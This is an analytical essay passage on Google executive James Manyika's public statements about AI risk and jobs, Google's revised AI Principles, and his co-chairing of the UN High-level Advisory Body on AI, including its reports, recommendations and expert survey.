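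The "two years is up" quotation in Kanchwala's October article matches what Manyika told Newton in May, though its placement alongside the Bloomberg remarks could make it look like a new judgement.

Manyika also doubted that AI had caused the fall in employment among young workers that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found in payroll records. He recalled that the sharp declines began around October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he attributed most of them to monetary policy and the aftermath of the pandemic. The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to AI. But shocks to individual firms did not account for the fall, so general economic conditions are probably not a complete explanation either. Although they disagree about AI's present effect on jobs, both men signed the extinction-risk statement.

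In 2024 Manyika said he did not think AI would replace doctors, nurses or tutors, "not in any conceivable future", according to Slashdot's *Google's James Manyika* (2024). This is harder to reconcile with extinction risk, because many arguments for that risk involve machines that surpass people at nearly everything, and such machines could presumably practise medicine. His other statements avoid this problem because they have a time limit. In 2021 he distinguished the next few decades from a world with AGI, and said he did not know what would happen to work in that world. In 2026 he told Newton that job loss would not keep him awake "for the next decade".

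With that limit, the two views are compatible. Mass job loss would require millions of employers to adopt AI, whereas a catastrophe might require only one dangerous system. Some catastrophes, such as a pandemic engineered with AI's help, wouldn't require machines that can do every job.

### The objection that Google is speeding up

De Vynck described a "duality" in Manyika's role as an executive who promotes AI and has signed a warning about it. Google calls its approach "bold and responsible". Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethics researcher who had been a visiting researcher at the company, told *The Washington Post* that the phrase "just sounds like a slogan".

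Competition has strengthened the objection. In May 2023, when a Marketplace reporter asked whether a race with Microsoft and OpenAI was compatible with responsibility, Manyika answered, "Well, I don't know about race", and said Google was moving at its own pace. By November 2026, NPR's *Can Google win the AI race without killing its cash cow?* (2026) described rivals pushing Google to spend a fortune to secure its future. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that DeepMind's leaders regularly discussed extreme risks in interviews but Google's leaders did not, and it quoted Pichai as saying that the biggest risk could be missing out. Manyika is a partial exception, though the institute's list of signatories omitted him because it covered only DeepMind.

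Google also withdrew some of its own promises. It had adopted its AI Principles in 2018, the year many employees protested against its AI work for the US military. They listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In a February 2025 post on Google's blog, Manyika and Hassabis announced a new version without the list. In its place, Google promised human oversight, testing and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Manyika and Hassabis pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development.

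This revision makes Google's voluntary commitments less reassuring, because the company replaced explicit prohibitions with principles that require case-by-case judgement, and its executives cited competition as part of the reason. The revision doesn't contradict the extinction-risk statement, since the old list dealt with particular uses of AI rather than with losing control of it.

Manyika responds to talk of a contest to build the most capable system by saying "It's a race to get it right". Kanchwala quotes the phrase without saying where Manyika used it. The phrase expresses a sensible aim but doesn't cover what Google would do if getting AI right meant falling behind. Manyika's principle that capability should not outrun risk management is more demanding, because it implies that a company should slow down when its safety work can't keep up. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't explain how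 Google would recognise that point, or whether it would slow down if its rivals did not.

Manyika had described this danger himself. In 2021 he told Perry that the incentives to deploy AI would be overwhelming and that people might, without malice, neglect its side effects in the rush. In his 2022 essay he wrote that competition could obstruct cooperation on safety, but also that stopping AI altogether "hardly seems realistic". If he is right, one company's withdrawal might achieve little, and an executive who worries about the risk could reasonably stay and try to reduce it. But every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all do, none slows down. Common rules could change that by binding rivals too, so Manyika's support for regulation, on record since at least December 2022, is an important part of his defence.

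## Co-chairing the United Nations advisory body on AI

Manyika's main opportunity to work on common rules came from the United Nations. On 26 October 2023, five months after Manyika signed the extinction-risk statement, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which had a year to recommend how countries should govern AI together. The body had little power of its own, but Henshall (2023) reported in the *Time* article *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* that its advice could shape a future UN agency for AI.

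The UN Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations. The body's draft slides, *Governing AI for Humanity*, give a figure of over 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Under the terms of reference, Guterres was to select the members from governments' nominations and an open call. A UN official told Henshall that the office of Amandeep Gill, Guterres's technology envoy and himself a member, had picked the group with input from other UN organisations.

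The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists, among others, a minister from the United Arab Emirates and the director of a Moscow university's AI centre. Besides Manyika, the group included other senior technology executives, one each from Sony, OpenAI and Microsoft, as Reuters reported in Gulf Business' *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023).

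The group was due to get its co-chairs at its first meeting, on 27 October. By 1 November the UN had appointed Manyika and Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, according to ITWeb's *Google exec Manyika to co-chair UN's AI advisory body* (2023). The terms of reference required two co-chairs but included no procedure for choosing them.

All members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their employers. Their two reports record a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. The reports are therefore weak evidence of what Manyika believes, though they show what he was willing to publish as co-chair.

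### The two reports

In December 2023, the members published the *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, which proposed five principles, including that AI should be governed in the public interest and in line with human rights law. They also described seven functions that international institutions would need to perform, and estimated how long each would take to set up. Regular scientific assessment might take 6 to 12 months, while enforcement, verification and an emergency response capacity with "off-switches" might take 36 months.

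The members wrote in the interim report that self-regulation by companies would not be enough and that states would have to enforce binding norms. This was a stronger commitment than Manyika's earlier general remarks in support of regulation.

The members then consulted widely, including at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 24 January 2024, and held 18 expert sessions on subjects from farming to the future of work. They released their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

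The advisory body's main argument for involving the UN was that most countries had no say elsewhere. It examined seven prominent AI agreements and forums outside the UN. Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) belonged to all of them, and 118 belonged to none. The body made seven recommendations.

| Recommendation | What it would do | Position in December 2026 |
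|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Volunteer experts publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on AI for development, and special reports on new dangers | Adopted in August 2025; preliminary report on 1 July 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Governments, companies and civil society meet twice a year to compare rules, share serious incidents voluntarily and discuss the panel's findings | Adopted in August 2025 but meets less often; first session on 6–7 July 2026 |
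| Standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies and civil society keep a register of definitions and of standards for testing AI, and look for gaps | Not part of the August 2025 resolution |
| Capacity network | Linked training centres offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs | Guterres promised proposals on capacity in July 2026 |
| Global fund | Public and private donors give money, computing power, data and models to countries that lack them | Not part of the August 2025 resolution |
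| Data framework | Countries agree on principles for the origin and use of training data, with model contracts and data trusts | Not part of the August 2025 resolution |
| AI office | A small office reporting to the Secretary-General supports the other six and advises on AI | Four UN bodies share the dialogue's secretariat |

### What governments adopted

The scientific panel and the policy dialogue are the clear successes. World leaders promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology adopted on 22 September 2024. The final report had come out only three days earlier, so negotiators must have settled most of the text beforehand, and the advisory body's members can't take all the credit. The UN General Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. It did so in resolution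 A/RES/79/325 (Fudan University, 2026).

The panel closely follows the recommendation. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are independent of governments and companies, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has released its first report* (2026). Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also signed the extinction-risk statement, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel warned in its preliminary report that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.

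Governments discussed these findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next session is in New York in May 2027 (United Nations, 2026), a gap of ten months, which is longer than the UN Advisory Body wanted. All 193 member states were invited to the dialogue, but wide participation may not produce agreement among the countries that build the most powerful systems. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) placed the Geneva meeting in a season of growing disagreement between the United States and China.

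The General Assembly's resolution created only the panel and the dialogue, which left the other five recommendations to separate decisions. At the launch of the panel's report in July 2026, Guterres said he would "soon" set out proposals to help countries build capacity, according to the United Nations (2026). The wording is too general to tell whether he meant a network, a fund or something else.

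The members had wanted a single AI office to coordinate their proposals. Instead, the dialogue's secretariat combines Guterres's executive office, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the ITU and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency). It does part of the work the members had intended for the AI office.

### How the members treated risk

For the final report, Gill's office surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024. It asked how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months.

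| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality, such as concentrated wealth and power | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% |
| Harm to workers, such as unemployment | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

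The bottom three rows also rank lowest among all 14. These experts worried less about job losses and loss of control, the two dangers that recur in Manyika's public record, than about disinformation or war.

The survey is a poor guide to extinction risk, however. It didn't ask about extinction, and an expert who feared a catastrophe in ten years could truthfully have reported no concern about the next 18 months. That answer would also have been consistent with Manyika's own position in 2021, that the risk was real but not close. The sample wasn't random. Gill's office invited people from its own and the members' networks, then added people others had referred. Half of the respondents came from the UN's group of Western European and allied countries. Experts from elsewhere were more worried about loss of control, averaging 3.28 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.95 for experts from that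 group.

The members wrote very little about extinction. In the interim report, they noted concern that uncontrollable AI might threaten humanity's existence, and debate about how to assess these threats. They also wrote that the possibility of "rogue AI escaping control" could not be ruled out, and wanted a global capacity to monitor and respond to such dangers.

In the final report, the members mentioned extinction, division and unemployment as fears of some people they had consulted. A footnote cites the Center for AI Safety's statement, which Manyika had signed. The members wrote that they did not know whether a utopian or dystopian future was more likely, and that they had focused on near-term opportunities and risks.

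### Why they did not recommend an agency

The UN had invited the members to consider a new international agency for AI, and they decided not to recommend one for the time being. They concluded from their consultations that no one had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They also found that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

The members said such an agency could set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, check that countries were keeping their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. One model was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy if they accept safeguards against making weapons. But the members pointed out that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while weapons based on AI probably won't be.

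The members suggested several events that might justify starting work on an agency, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI, signs of "superintelligence", and the use of systems that no one could trace to a person, company or state. They acknowledged that waiting for a threat to emerge could leave it too late to respond, and proposed that the scientific panel watch for threats.

The first of these triggers is too vague to be much use. The members had already written in 2023 that AI might escape control, so in one sense the prospect existed before the final report. They did not specify how likely a loss of control would have to become, or what evidence would show that it had. Their choice was politically realistic, but anyone who takes extinction risk as seriously as the statement's signatories ask could reasonably want a clearer trigger.

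Guterres has since asked for more than the seven recommendations. At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

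The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use the panel and the dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI and common ways to verify risks, and that companies must be accountable too, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The members had listed standards and verification among the jobs of a possible agency. Guterres called for a framework, not an agency, and governments will decide whether to meet his deadline.

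### What Manyika wrote with his colleagues

Two joint articles are closer to Manyika's own voice than the reports are, although he shared the writing. The first, *What Global AI Governance Must Do* (Bremmer, Artigas et al., 2023), accompanied the interim report. Ian Bremmer, Artigas, Manyika and Marietje Schaake, who formed the UN Advisory Body's executive committee, observed that some people focus on "end-of-humanity scenarios" and others on present harms, but argued that both groups find the risks of ungoverned AI unacceptable. They wanted the world to be able to monitor and respond to destabilising incidents, as central banks do in financial crises, and perhaps to take enforcement action.

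Artigas and Manyika wrote the second article, *Unlocking AI's potential for all* (2024), to accompany the final report, and The Jordan Times carried it. They focused on countries that lacked computing power, data and skilled people. They called for guardrails that could adapt as AI changed, and considered it just as important to seize AI's opportunities as to guard against its harms. They did not mention extinction, loss of control or enforcement.

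The emphasis shifted between the articles as it did between the reports, so Manyika had not necessarily become less worried. Both articles were short and promoted a group's proposals. But someone who read only the 2024 article would not guess that he had signed a warning about extinction 16 months earlier.

Three days after that article first appeared, Manyika and Artigas were among 21 signatories of the Manhattan Declaration, a ten-point text on the scientific understanding of AI, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*. Like the UN Advisory Body's first recommendation, the declaration treats shared scientific knowledge as the starting point for policy.

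### A Google executive as co-chair

Manyika's role at the UN raises an obvious question about conflict of interest, because he was helping to lead work on how the world should govern AI while employed by Google, one of the companies that any rules would affect most. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, issued when the final report came out, Guterres recalled serious concerns that a small group of countries and companies held the power over AI.

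There is a good case for including industry, because companies know things about their systems that governments don't, and rules written without that knowledge may not work. The members also pointed out that leading AI companies often have more influence over how people use their technology than most countries acting alone. These arguments are more persuasive for including company experts than for making one of them co-chair, because a co-chair can influence the agenda and speaks for the group in public.

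The UN relied mainly on the body's mix of members to keep its work impartial. Asked about conflicts of interest in October 2023, the UN official told Henshall that impartiality would "come about organically" as members brought in their various interests. Manyika shared the chair with a government official, and the 37 other members could object to a draft. These are real checks, but they depend on members knowing what their colleagues have at stake. The terms of reference contain no rule on disclosing interests or stepping aside from particular decisions. The members wrote in their interim report that global institutions must prevent conflicts of interest if they want public trust.

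Serving in a personal capacity is also a limited safeguard. It meant Manyika did not speak for Google, but he kept his job there, and his 2024 article with Artigas listed both his Google and UN titles.

The final report doesn't seem written to serve a company's interests. The members rejected leaving AI to markets alone, and called it deeply unfair to put governance in the hands of a few developers or the countries that host them. The decision against an agency is not good evidence of Google's influence, because it would suit a company that preferred light oversight but would equally suit governments that did not want to pay for an agency or submit to it.

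Manyika's own work is easiest to recognise in the pages on the economy. A box on AI's economic benefits cites an article he wrote with the economist Michael Spence. The box also reports research, including from the International Labour Organization, suggesting that AI is more likely to assist workers than to displace them in the foreseeable future, which is close to Manyika's own view.
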